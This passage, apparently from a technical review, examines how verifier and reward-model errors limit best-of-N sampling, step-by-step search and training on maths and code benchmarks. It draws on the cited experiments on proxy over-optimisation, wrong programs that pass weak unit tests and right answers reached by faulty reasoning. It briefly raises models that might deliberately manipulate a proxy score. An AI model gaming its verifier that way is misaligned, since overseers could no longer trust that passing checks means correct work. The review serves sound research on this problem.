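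These results are consistent with light-tailed errors but do not establish them, because the authors measured the distribution of the scores, and the error is only one part of a score. They also say that the independence assumption probably fails in practice and that future reward models may behave differently.

### Where the assumptions give way

All of these formulas assume that the samples for a problem are independent. That is reasonable when a generator answers the same prompt many times in parallel. The assumption fails when the generator revises its earlier attempts and in beam search, where surviving solutions share their opening steps, so the formulas do not directly cover those methods.

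They also hold the verifier's error rates fixed, but those rates depend on both the verifier and the generator. A stronger generator makes different mistakes, which may be harder to spot. Stroebl and colleagues (2024) observed this in resampling experiments with unit tests, and Iyengar repeated the analysis with 17 models on a set of programming problems. The tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o.

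For verifiers that give scores, the cause may be simpler. Iyengar compared a 70-billion-parameter generator with an 8-billion-parameter one under 19 reward models. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted wrong answers more often from the larger generator than from the smaller one. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did, about what chance would give. The larger generator's right and wrong answers both scored higher, and the reward models could still tell them apart about as well as before.

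An error of that kind does no harm to best-of-N. Wahi gives the simplest case, in which the proxy score equals the true score plus a constant. Every score is wrong, and the error as Huang and colleagues measure it can be arbitrarily large, but the ranking is perfect and accuracy cannot decline as N grows. The constant can differ between problems because best-of-N compares only answers to the same problem. The same kind of error can harm accept/reject sampling. In the cookie example, adding 0.35 to every score raises solution 1, which contains a multiplication error, from 0.20 to 0.55, so a threshold of 0.5 would now accept it.

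## Controlled experiments in which the true score is known

The accuracy of best-of-N can rise for thousands of samples before it falls, so finding the turning point requires true scores for a very large number of answers. Human judgements on that scale cost too much, so some researchers use a fixed model or program to define the true score, while others start with a perfect verifier and add a known amount of error. Both designs keep the generator fixed and vary the verifier or the number of samples, so any change in the true score must come from the selection.

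### A large reward model in place of human judges

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, built to predict human preferences, as the truth. This model, which they called the gold model, scored both answers in each of 100,000 pairs, and the higher-scored answer was labeled the better one. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. A 1.2-billion-parameter generator then answered a wide range of instructions, best-of-N selected the answer with the highest proxy score, and the gold model scored that answer.

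As N grew, the average gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. One formula fits the gold scores under every proxy:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}} .$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over a single sample, KL is $\log N - (N-1)/N$ as in the previous section, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each proxy. The curve is a parabola in $d$ that peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and returns to zero at twice that value. Because $d$ grows so slowly with N, returning to zero gain takes far more samples than reaching the peak. A search that peaked at N = 30 would not fall back to the quality of a single sample until N reached about 46,000.

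Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data only up to N = 1,000, and its prediction held when they ran the search up to N = 60,000. Dorner and colleagues proved that results at small N can't guarantee anything about large N, so the formula's success with these reward models doesn't mean it will hold for others.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and their peaks were higher and came later. Both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, whatever the size of the proxy. Below that, the proxies barely did better than chance. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693, and training on 2,000 comparisons lowered the average loss only to 0.686. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times gave a loss of 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

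One of their tests paired a weak verifier with a stronger generator. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, they replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter generator with a 6-billion-parameter one, 500 times the size of the proxy. The larger generator started from a higher gold score and gained less from selection, but the KL distance at which its gold score peaked and the gap between proxy and gold scores were both almost unchanged. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results. The stronger generator therefore did not cause over-optimisation sooner, though two generator sizes are too few to establish a trend.

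Ordinary noise can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true score $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. The expected true score of an answer with proxy score $x$ is then

$$x \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)} ,$$

which is less than $x$ but never stops rising. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mostly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in training, for example, a proxy may go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They also warned that the curves might break down for models capable of deliberately manipulating a proxy, which theirs were not.

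The smooth parabola appears only in averages over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a description of a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55.

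The gold model rated the pothole above the sponge, so the pothole counts as the better answer in this experiment. The design measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but it does not measure whether the gold model itself departs from what people want. The proxies and the gold model also share an architecture, so they may share errors that a human judge would not make.

### How much more data buys

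Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which true scores are normally distributed. If M is the number of comparisons, the best achievable gain grows like

$$\sqrt{\min\{\text{KL}, \log M\}} .$$

Further search stops helping once the KL distance passes roughly $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Since the KL distance of best-of-N is close to $\log N$, the useful number of samples grows roughly in proportion to $M$. The gain from search grows much more slowly. Squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 600 to 360,000, raises the gain by about 41%.

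Their experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, a 4-billion-parameter generator, and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, ran best-of-N up to N = 8,192 on 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks and a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, a difference too small to favor either clearly. The data do rule out growth in proportion to M (57%) or to its square root (80%). The pattern held when random noise changed a third of the training labels.

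Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so larger training sets also covered more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the greater variety of prompts rather than the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues also found each peak using the gold scores, which a user would not have.

### Tests that let through a set share of wrong programs

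An experimenter with an answer key can set a verifier's error rate directly. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) did this for 28 programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. They chose problems that Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, solved at least once in 512 attempts but less than 70% of the time. A program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests, about 40 per problem.

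For each problem, the researchers assembled three weak verifiers, small sets of tests that rejected about 25%, 50% and 75% of the wrong programs among the 512. Some tests came from the benchmark, and Qwen3-8B wrote the inputs for the others. The researchers kept a generated input only if all the correct programs gave the same output for it. The weakest verifiers had 1.3 tests on average and the strongest of the three had 1.5, so their strength depended almost entirely on which tests they contained.

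These verifiers should accept nearly every correct program, so the ceiling from the previous section is easy to calculate. The table assumes they accept every correct program.

| Wrong programs rejected | Ceiling, p = 0.2 | Ceiling, p = 0.01 | Samples until 95% of searches accept a program, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 1.3% | 3 |
| 50% | 33% | 2.0% | 5 |
| 75% | 50% | 3.9% | 11 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 299 |

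A weak verifier soon accepts a program, usually a wrong one, and sampling more than a handful brings little further gain. Hundreds of samples are useful only with a nearly perfect verifier. Consistent with this, Yoshiyama and colleagues found that sampling more programs and filtering them helped mainly when the verifier was strong.

These verifiers were built to test a different use of the computation, in which the model writes practice problems related to the target and a copy of the model is trained on them without consulting the target's verifier. With no verifier, this method raised average accuracy by 35 percentage points. On the nine problems that Qwen3-8B solved less than 10% of the time, it gained almost nothing, and filtering the original model's samples with the strongest verifiers did slightly better.

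### One faulty verifier for selection and for training

In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) made a verifier accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones. OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, wrote 32 solutions to each of 512 GSM8K questions. A single sample was right 20.9% of the time. The verifier was a program with the answer key, and Hou reversed a random 10%, 30% or 50% of its verdicts. Another version checked only whether the answer had the required format.

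| Selection from 32 samples | Accuracy | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Exact verifier | 77.2% | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% | 57% |
| Majority vote, no verifier | 45.5% | 44% |
| 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% | 14% |
| Format check only | 21.3% | 1% |
| 50% of verdicts reversed | 21.1% | 0% |

A verifier that gave the right verdict 70% of the time did much worse than a plain majority vote.

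Hou attributes the losses to the top candidates having such close scores that a small error can change the winner. That explanation doesn't fit a verifier that only passes or fails an answer, and the ceiling formula accounts for the losses better. With 10% of verdicts reversed, the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the generator solved each question 20.9% of the time, the ceiling would be 70%. The measured 53% is lower because questions vary in difficulty.

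The format check fails because it accepts almost every answer. On the GSM8K test questions, the untrained model put 94% of its answers in the right format, including all the correct ones and about 93% of the wrong ones. A verifier with those rates can raise accuracy by only about one percentage point.

Randomly reversing the verifier's judgments gives a concave ROC curve as long as the verifier is still right more often than wrong, so best-of-N accuracy can only rise and level off as N grows. The experiment measures the level at which accuracy stops rising, and it cannot reproduce the decline that Gao and colleagues observed.

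Hou then used the same faulty verifiers to train the model. The training method, GRPO, samples eight answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Training with the exact verifier raised accuracy from 18.3% to 44.4%. With 10% of verdicts reversed, two runs reached 42.1% and 45.9%, so the errors did not measurably reduce accuracy. With 30% reversed, two runs kept 61% and 83% of the gain on a separate set of questions, whereas selection kept 14%. Training with the format check kept 30% and 16% of the gain, and the model learned to produce the right format 97% of the time.

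The difference comes from averaging. If $\epsilon$ is the share of verdicts that are reversed, the expected reward is $1-\epsilon$ for a correct answer and $\epsilon$ for a wrong one. Correct answers still receive higher rewards on average, and GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which offsets much of the shrinkage in the gap. The remaining noise averages out over the roughly 20,000 verdicts in a training run. Selection uses only 32 verdicts per question, so one false acceptance can decide the result.

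*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) supports the training result, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters and three runs per setting. Accepting 10% of wrong answers lowered average accuracy after GRPO training from 48.4% to 46.8%, and rejecting 10% of correct answers lowered it to 47.8%. Hou's comparison is less secure because it included only one training run with the exact verifier and the two halves of the study used different questions. However, the gap at 30% is too large for these limitations to explain easily.

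### Errors in a robot's simulator

A verifier can also give graded scores and make mistakes because its model of the world is wrong. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, tested this case with a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The robot and its surroundings were simulated. At each decision the model proposed up to 75 short movements. The verifier simulated each one five control steps ahead, scored it for safety and task progress, and picked the one with the best combined score.

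The researchers put three kinds of error into the verifier's simulation. One added random noise of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects, another made the simulated arm respond too weakly to commands, and the third made it respond too strongly. The robot's actual surroundings stayed unchanged, and a copy of the simulator without these errors rescored the chosen movements. The tests covered 60 cases with ten attempts each.

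With one proposal per decision, the robot completed the task safely in 43.8% of attempts and broke a safety rule in 10.3%. The table gives the results with 75 proposals. In softened selection, the verifier picks a candidate at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the candidates' scores.

| Verifier | Safe completion, top score | Violations, top score | Safe completion, softened | Violations, softened |
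|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 49.8% | 4.5% | not reported | not reported |
| Noisy positions | 44.5% | 9.8% | 45.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm too weak | 48.7% | 7.8% | 53.0% | 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 47.8% | 9.5% | 52.2% | 7.2% |

Averaged over the three kinds of error, more search with a damaged verifier helped a little. It improved safe completion about half as much as more search with an undamaged verifier did, and reduced violations about a fifth as much.

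Safe completion declined at larger N in some groups of tasks. In the hardest tasks near a simulated human, with the arm too strong, it fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. In a repeat with 18 attempts per case, safe completion fell similarly, from 77% to 64%. In the easiest obstacle tasks with the same error, it fell from 34% at N = 30 to 14% at N = 50 and then partly recovered, but the pattern was weaker in the repeat. Khattar and colleagues picked these groups after seeing the results, so they show that declines can happen but provide little evidence of how often.

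The verifier's own scores for these two groups also fell between N = 30 and N = 75, so they are not clean cases of over-optimisation either. A frying-pan task with noisy positions fits the definition better. As N rose from 5 to 75, the predicted score of the chosen movements rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while their score in the undamaged simulator fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed this task with the noisy verifier, but always completed it with the undamaged verifier at large N.

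The researchers also reused saved decisions with noisy positions, considered only movements that the verifier predicted to be safe, and counted how many of the chosen movements were unsafe. The count rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. Part of that increase may arise because the five-candidate count omits 268 decisions in which none of the first five candidates was predicted to be safe, while the 75-candidate count includes them. With the errors in arm strength, the count also rose, from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42. A filter that uses the same verifier's predictions cannot remove these unsafe choices.

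The gains from softened selection are modest. The uncertainty is about plus or minus three points for the safe-completion figures in the table and one to two points for the violation figures. The best degree of softening differed between the three errors. The researchers tried four degrees on the same cases they report, so the best results probably overstate the method's benefit slightly. With either error in arm strength, softened selection led to more safe completions than top-score selection with the undamaged verifier, but also to more violations. The extra completions may be due to chance, but the undamaged verifier is also imperfect. It evaluates only the next five steps, and a movement that scores well over five steps may not help to finish the task.

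### Whether real verifiers err in the same way

These experiments change only the verifier or the number of samples, so they can show that verifier errors cause the lost accuracy. How accuracy changes with the number of samples depends on the kind of error, which experimenters choose when they inject errors.

Real verifiers rarely accept wrong answers and reject correct ones at the same rate. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors in training, cites a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. It also cites AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. On a problem with p = 0.2, the ceiling formula gives 38% for the first and 88% for the second, because an unlimited search can make up for rejected correct answers by drawing more samples. However,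 the wrong answers in the AceMath test were artificially corrupted and may have been easier to reject than a generator's own mistakes.

A verifier's errors also depend on what an answer contains. In *Checking the Checkers*, Llama-3-70B, used as a judge, accepted answers consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase 81% of the time on average, and GPT-4o accepted them 15% of the time. Reversing verdicts at random doesn't reproduce this kind of weakness, which a search can find repeatedly.

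Average accuracy can be higher when a verifier's errors attach to particular answers than when they are independent across samples. Suppose again that p = 0.2, and that all wrong samples give the same final answer. If the verifier errs independently on 10% of samples, best-of-N levels off at 69%. If it judges each distinct final answer once, with the same 10% chance of error, and repeats that verdict for every copy, average accuracy reaches about 85%. The remaining failures are concentrated on questions where the verifier misjudged an answer, and drawing more samples doesn't correct them.

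The programming experiment is closer to real conditions than random reversals are, because its wrong programs pass when the tests miss their bugs. Gao and colleagues did not inject errors, since their proxies developed errors during training.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a study of training models on their own mathematical solutions, checks one prediction of the ceiling formula with a working verifier. The researchers grouped problems by how many attempts the generator needed before the verifier accepted one, and human experts re-marked a random sample of the accepted solutions. The more attempts a problem had needed, the larger the share of accepted solutions that were wrong. Language-model judges also re-marked solutions, but they underestimated how often the verifier was wrong.

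## Benchmark tests of choosing among complete answers

Mathematics and programming benchmarks come with answer keys or test suites, so experimenters can have a real verifier, with its own errors, choose among thousands of solutions and then count how often it chose correctly. The first such tests used models that are now long out of date, but later work has mostly refined their results.

### How far more samples help

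Cobbe and colleagues used GPT-3 models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters on GSM8K, their own collection of grade-school maths problems. They gave the generator only two passes over the training problems, because with longer training its samples became too similar and coverage fell. A 6-billion-parameter generator, with a verifier of the same size choosing among 100 samples, did slightly better than the 175-billion-parameter model answering once. The verifier helped only when the training set was large, probably because with few problems it memorised correct answers before it learned to recognise correct reasoning.

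With the 6-billion-parameter pair, accuracy rose until about 400 samples per problem and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" eventually outweighs the benefits of search. The generator had no access to the verifier's scores, so these solutions were ordinary mistakes that happened to score very highly. Choosing the answer by a vote among several top-ranked solutions improved accuracy. The best number of solutions to include was 3 to 5 with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200, so the verifier's ranking was still useful near the top even when its first choice was unreliable.

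Two years later, Lightman and colleagues, including Cobbe, ran a larger test on harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. The generator, the PRM and the ORM all started from the same GPT-4 base model. Choosing the solution the PRM scored highest among the 1,860 solved 78.2% of the problems. The PRM beat both the ORM and a majority vote at every number of samples, and its lead grew as the number increased. The ORM did only slightly better than the vote.

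Neither reward model showed an overall decline like the one in 2021. But when Lightman and colleagues split the problems by difficulty, the ORM's accuracy on the easiest fifth fell slightly as N grew, while the PRM's did not. A generator gets most of its samples right on such problems, so extra samples add few new successes and some wrong answers that the reward model scores too highly.

Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from two Llama-3 models, on 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH. They compared majority voting, best-of-N and score-weighted voting, the last two using an 8-billion-parameter reward model that ranked highly for reasoning on a public leaderboard. All three methods levelled off at around 100 samples. For the smaller generator on MATH, increasing the samples from 100 to 10,000 raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample,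 from 82.9% to 98.44% (126 problems). Over the same range, the accuracy of the selection method that improved most rose from 40.50% to 41.41% (53 problems).

The plateau at 100 samples is specific to those verifiers. Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM on 800,000 human labels for problems from the same benchmark, whereas Brown and colleagues used an existing reward model. But plateaus were also common when Yano and colleagues rescored the same answers with six reward models.

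### Rare correct answers

Majority voting levels off because, with unlimited samples, it returns the generator's most probable answer. It then fails on every problem where some wrong answer is more common than the right one. If the correct answer makes up 20% of samples and a particular wrong one makes up 30%, drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to choose the wrong one.

*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that the accuracy of both plain and score-weighted voting converges to a limit as the number of samples grows. The limit depends only on the generator and, for weighted voting, the reward model. In weighted voting, an answer's total score grows in proportion to its probability times its average score. In the example, if correct solutions score 0.8 on average and the common mistake scores 0.5, the correct answer wins with 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 against 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the mistake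 scored 0.6 on average, it would win with 0.18. A reward model that scores correct solutions higher on average than incorrect ones raises the limit above that of plain voting, and weighted voting consistently did better in the paper's experiments.

Best-of-N can select a correct answer even when it is rare. One problem in Lightman and colleagues' paper is to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The generator solved it in 0.1% of attempts, or about two in 1,860, and the PRM ranked a correct solution first. In a weighted vote, two solutions could hardly outweigh hundreds of others, whatever their scores. Across the whole test set, though, combining the PRM's scores with voting was about as accurate as taking the PRM's top choice.

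The same PRM missed mistakes that a careful reader would catch. In another problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the problem asks for the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The answer is 1/3, because after Alice's move two of Bob's six balls are the colour she gave him. The generator counted only one of the two and got 1/6, and the PRM did not detect the error.

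Checking the reasoning can help a verifier find a rare correct answer only if the generator reached that answer by sound reasoning and not by a guess. To test this, Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions in which the smaller Llama model's answer matched the key. They judged the reasoning sound in 96 and faulty in six. The other three came from a problem whose key was wrong. On problems that the model solved in at most 10% of attempts, the reasoning was sound in 11 of the 12 solutions with a valid key. The reward model therefore had sound reasoning to recognise on GSM8K. They did not make the same check on MATH, where the gap between coverage and selected accuracy was large.

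### Training labels and model size

*Let's Verify Step by Step* trained its large PRM and ORM on different sets of solutions, as well as different kinds of label. The PRM's set had 75,000 solutions, most of them chosen because an earlier version of the PRM had rated them highly although their answers were wrong. The ORM's set was a random sample about ten times as large. Either the selection or the size of the sets could have affected the result.

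Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with smaller models, which had used about 200 times less computation in pretraining. They took one set of solutions and labelled it in three ways, with the large PRM standing in for human annotators:

- The large PRM marked each step up to the first error.
- The large PRM marked the whole solution as correct or incorrect.
- A program compared the final answer with the key.

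Reward models trained on the step labels were best at choosing among 500 samples, whatever the amount of training data. Those trained on the large PRM's labels for whole solutions did better than those trained on final answers alone. Both of these methods used one label per solution, so the gap probably comes from solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

Uesato and colleagues had found little difference between process and outcome labels on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues think the amount of data explains this. In their results, a small number of process labels worked about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and the advantage of process labels appeared once there were many of them.

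They also tested the large models on exams too recent to have been in their training data. The table gives each method's accuracy with 100 samples per question.

| Examination | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
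| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM scored highest on all four tests. The ORM beat majority voting overall only because voting did badly on the AMC, a mathematics competition. On the three school-leaving examinations, majority voting, which uses no verifier, did better than the ORM. The samples are small, and each calculus question is worth more than two percentage points, but the ORM trailed voting by about five questions in calculus.

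Later work has qualified the case for PRMs. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues in which existing PRMs typically failed to generalise to problems harder than GSM8K and MATH. They also did worse than language models that were simply prompted to criticise each step. According to *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), PRMs still have difficulty finding the first error in a solution. The large advantage in 2023 came from a PRM as capable as its generator, with an unusually large set of human labels for the problems at hand. A smaller PRM trained on cheaper labels may not have that advantage.

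Cobbe and colleagues made the most direct early test of a smaller verifier by varying the sizes of the generator and the verifier separately. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and verification remained effective even when the verifier was much smaller than the generator. They suspected that the verifier often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" rather than checking the solution thoroughly.

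The comparison between the two pairings is weaker evidence for small verifiers than it looks. It compares final accuracy, and the large generator is already more accurate on a single sample, so its pairing would have won even if both verifiers had produced the same verification gain. The small verifier had also learned from labelled samples of the generator it was judging, and coarse rules learned that way could easily fail on a different generator. A supervisor who cannot tell which of the generator's answers are correct could not produce such labels.

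### Unit tests as the verifier

Programming benchmarks replace the trained verifier with a test suite. In Brown and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, solved 15.9% of the software issues in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt and 56% with 250 attempts. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. But the same tests selected and graded the programs, so the accuracy of the selected programs necessarily equals coverage, and a wrong program that passes the tests counts as a success.

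Brown and colleagues also found problems with the tests. For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues, the tests could give different results when rerun on the same program, although leaving these issues out hardly changed the overall result. In CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, they ran the tests on solutions that the benchmark lists as correct. At least one of these solutions failed for 35 of 122 problems, sometimes because the tests accepted only one output where the problem allowed several.

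Measuring how many wrong programs pass a set of tests requires a second, stricter set. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used HumanEval and MBPP, two benchmarks of short Python tasks. Both come with a few unit tests per task, and extended versions called HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more. The original tests served as the verifier, and a program counted as correct if it also passed the extended ones. Stroebl and colleagues collected at least 200 programs per task and model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+, from models ranging from Vicuna-7B to GPT-4o.

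They left out tasks on which some program passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. This left 150 tasks in HumanEval+ and 321 in MBPP+, so the verifier's only errors were accepting incorrect programs. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

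Stroebl and colleagues then estimated each model's ceiling, the share of its accepted programs that are correct. Models with lower single-attempt accuracy had lower ceilings, and the relationship was nearly linear across model families. Tasks with poor tests accounted for most of this relationship. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct.

This result and Iyengar's repetition of the analysis, in which the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B and 31% of those by GPT-4o, can both be true. Iyengar's rates are shares of wrong programs, while Stroebl and colleagues report shares of accepted ones. Suppose a weak generator solves a task in 10% of attempts, a strong one solves it in 90%, and the tests have those two false-accept rates. Then 12% of the weak generator's accepted programs are wrong, compared with only 3% of the strong generator's,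 because the strong generator makes far fewer mistakes, even though the tests miss a larger share of them.

The example also shows when more attempts cannot make a weak model as accurate as a stronger one. The strong generator is right 90% of the time on its first attempt, without any tests, while the weak generator's accepted programs are right only 88% of the time. In the experiment, many of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of samples. The estimates for the weakest models are the least certain. On some tasks, none of their programs passed the original tests, even after 1,000 attempts in one case, and the main estimates exclude those tasks.

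This experiment used the same tests for every generator, and the generator was the weak component, so it does not show how a weaker verifier would affect a fixed strong generator. It is relevant to that case only in showing the effect of false acceptances. The tests made little difference for GPT-4o because it solved most of the tasks on the first attempt, and its accuracy hardly changed with more attempts.

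### When a wrong answer has a cost

Most benchmarks score a wrong answer the same as no answer, so trying again never lowers the score in accept/reject sampling. In practice, a program with a hidden bug may be worse than no program. Stroebl and colleagues assigned 1 to a correct program and 0 to finding no program that passed, and subtracted 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 for a wrong program that passed. They varied the maximum number of attempts, reordering the samples at random 1,000 times.

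The best limit on attempts was often below 10, even though the calculation included no penalty for computation. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. When the penalty was high enough, the best limit was zero, so the user would do better not to use the model.

The reason is that tasks differ in difficulty. Stroebl and colleagues fitted a simple model for Llama 3.1 8B in which 58% of tasks are easy and the rest are hard. The generator solves easy tasks 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures give the following chances that the search ends at each attempt.

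| Attempt | Ends with a correct program | Ends with a wrong program | Correct programs per wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 0.6 |

Most easy tasks are finished after one attempt. If the tests reject the first program, the chance that the task is easy drops from 58% to 17%, and a second rejection lowers it to 3%. Later attempts therefore go almost entirely to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong than right.

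Another attempt is worth making if the number in the last column is larger than the penalty for a wrong program. At a penalty of 1, it is best to stop after two attempts, and at a penalty of 2, after one. Above 5.1, even the first attempt is not worth making. Below about 0.6, it is best to keep sampling for as long as the budget allows. With unlimited attempts, the share of tasks solved rises from 56% to 72%, and the other 28% end with a wrong program that passed the tests.

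The low limits therefore depend on how harmful an error is as well as on the verifier, and Stroebl and colleagues do not claim to know how much harm errors do in any real use. As the number of attempts grew, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose steeply with Llama 3.1 70B but slowly with the Code Llama and Command models, so the best number of attempts for those models was much higher when errors did little harm. The researchers could not explain the difference.

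Stroebl and colleagues asked the models to follow rules on naming, line length and comments. Wrong programs that passed the original tests broke these rules more often than correct programs did. A style check might therefore catch some of the errors that the tests miss, though Stroebl and colleagues did not try this.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Mathematics benchmarks have a similar weakness, because they usually grade only the final answer. For *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research Asia had people read solutions that automatic grading had marked as correct. The annotators looked for miscalculations, logical errors, misunderstood concepts and missing steps, and ignored slips that did not matter to the result. Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters had generated the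 solutions to problems from three benchmarks of increasing difficulty. Reward models had selected the solutions by best-of-N, weighted voting or tree search.

Accuracy generally rose with N under both kinds of grading, but the gap between them persisted, so more search did not eliminate faulty solutions with right answers. The accuracy that benchmarks usually report for selected answers is therefore too high for a user who needs a valid solution and not just the right number. Among Qwen2.5-Math-72B's solutions with right answers, a larger share had faulty reasoning on harder benchmarks. This is consistent with Brown and colleagues' finding of few faulty solutions on grade-school problems.

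How serious the problem is depends partly on the definition of a fault, which includes skipping a step even when every statement in the solution is true. Llama 3.1 70B had a higher rate of faulty solutions than Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a far smaller model specialised in mathematics, mainly because it skipped more steps and made more logical errors. Some of its faulty solutions may therefore have been incomplete rather than wrong.

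Automatic grading inflated coverage (pass@N) the most, because coverage includes every lucky guess. On problems from AIME, a difficult competition, pass@N was far above best-of-N under automatic grading, but the difference was much smaller when people graded the reasoning. In Brown and colleagues' study, a language model with 160 million parameters had 57% coverage on MATH after 10,000 attempts, compared with 0.27% after one. Much of that coverage is probably luck, since many answers in MATH are small whole numbers. The study also found a 57-point gap between coverage and the accuracy of selected answers for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH. That gap may therefore overstate what a perfect judge of reasoning could recover.

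Automatic graders cannot yet replace the human readers in this kind of test. Wang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5-Math-72B and GPT-4o to find the faulty solutions in the same set, and none did so reliably. The study did not use models trained to reason at length before answering, either as generators or as graders. Such models have since become standard for hard mathematics.

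## Benchmark tests of step-by-step search with process reward models

Best-of-N uses the verifier's scores only on finished answers, while beam search uses them after every step and cannot recover a partial solution it has discarded. If beam search keeps a correct ten-step solution with probability 0.95 at each step, it keeps it through all ten with probability $0.95^{10}$, or 60%. Over 24 steps, the probability falls to 29%. To keep a correct solution through ten steps 90% of the time, the PRM would have to preserve it about 99% of the time at each step.

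This arithmetic treats the rounds as independent and assumes only one correct path. Several beams are often correct, and the search needs to keep only one of them. But beams share their opening steps and are subject to the same PRM errors, so a single misjudgement can remove several correct beams at once.

Step-by-step search also has a large advantage because it spends less computation on solutions that have already gone wrong. Suppose a generator gets each of ten steps right with probability 0.8 and never recovers from a wrong one, so a single attempt succeeds 11% of the time. The simplest search generates several candidates for each step and keeps the one with the highest score. The table compares it with best-of-N when both generate the same number of steps. In the 95% columns, the verifier picks a correct candidate 95% of the time when there is one.

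| Candidates | Choice after every step, perfect PRM | Choice after every step, 95% | Choice at the end only, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 59% | 35% |
| 8 | 100% | 60% | 57% |
| 16 | 100% | 60% | 80% |

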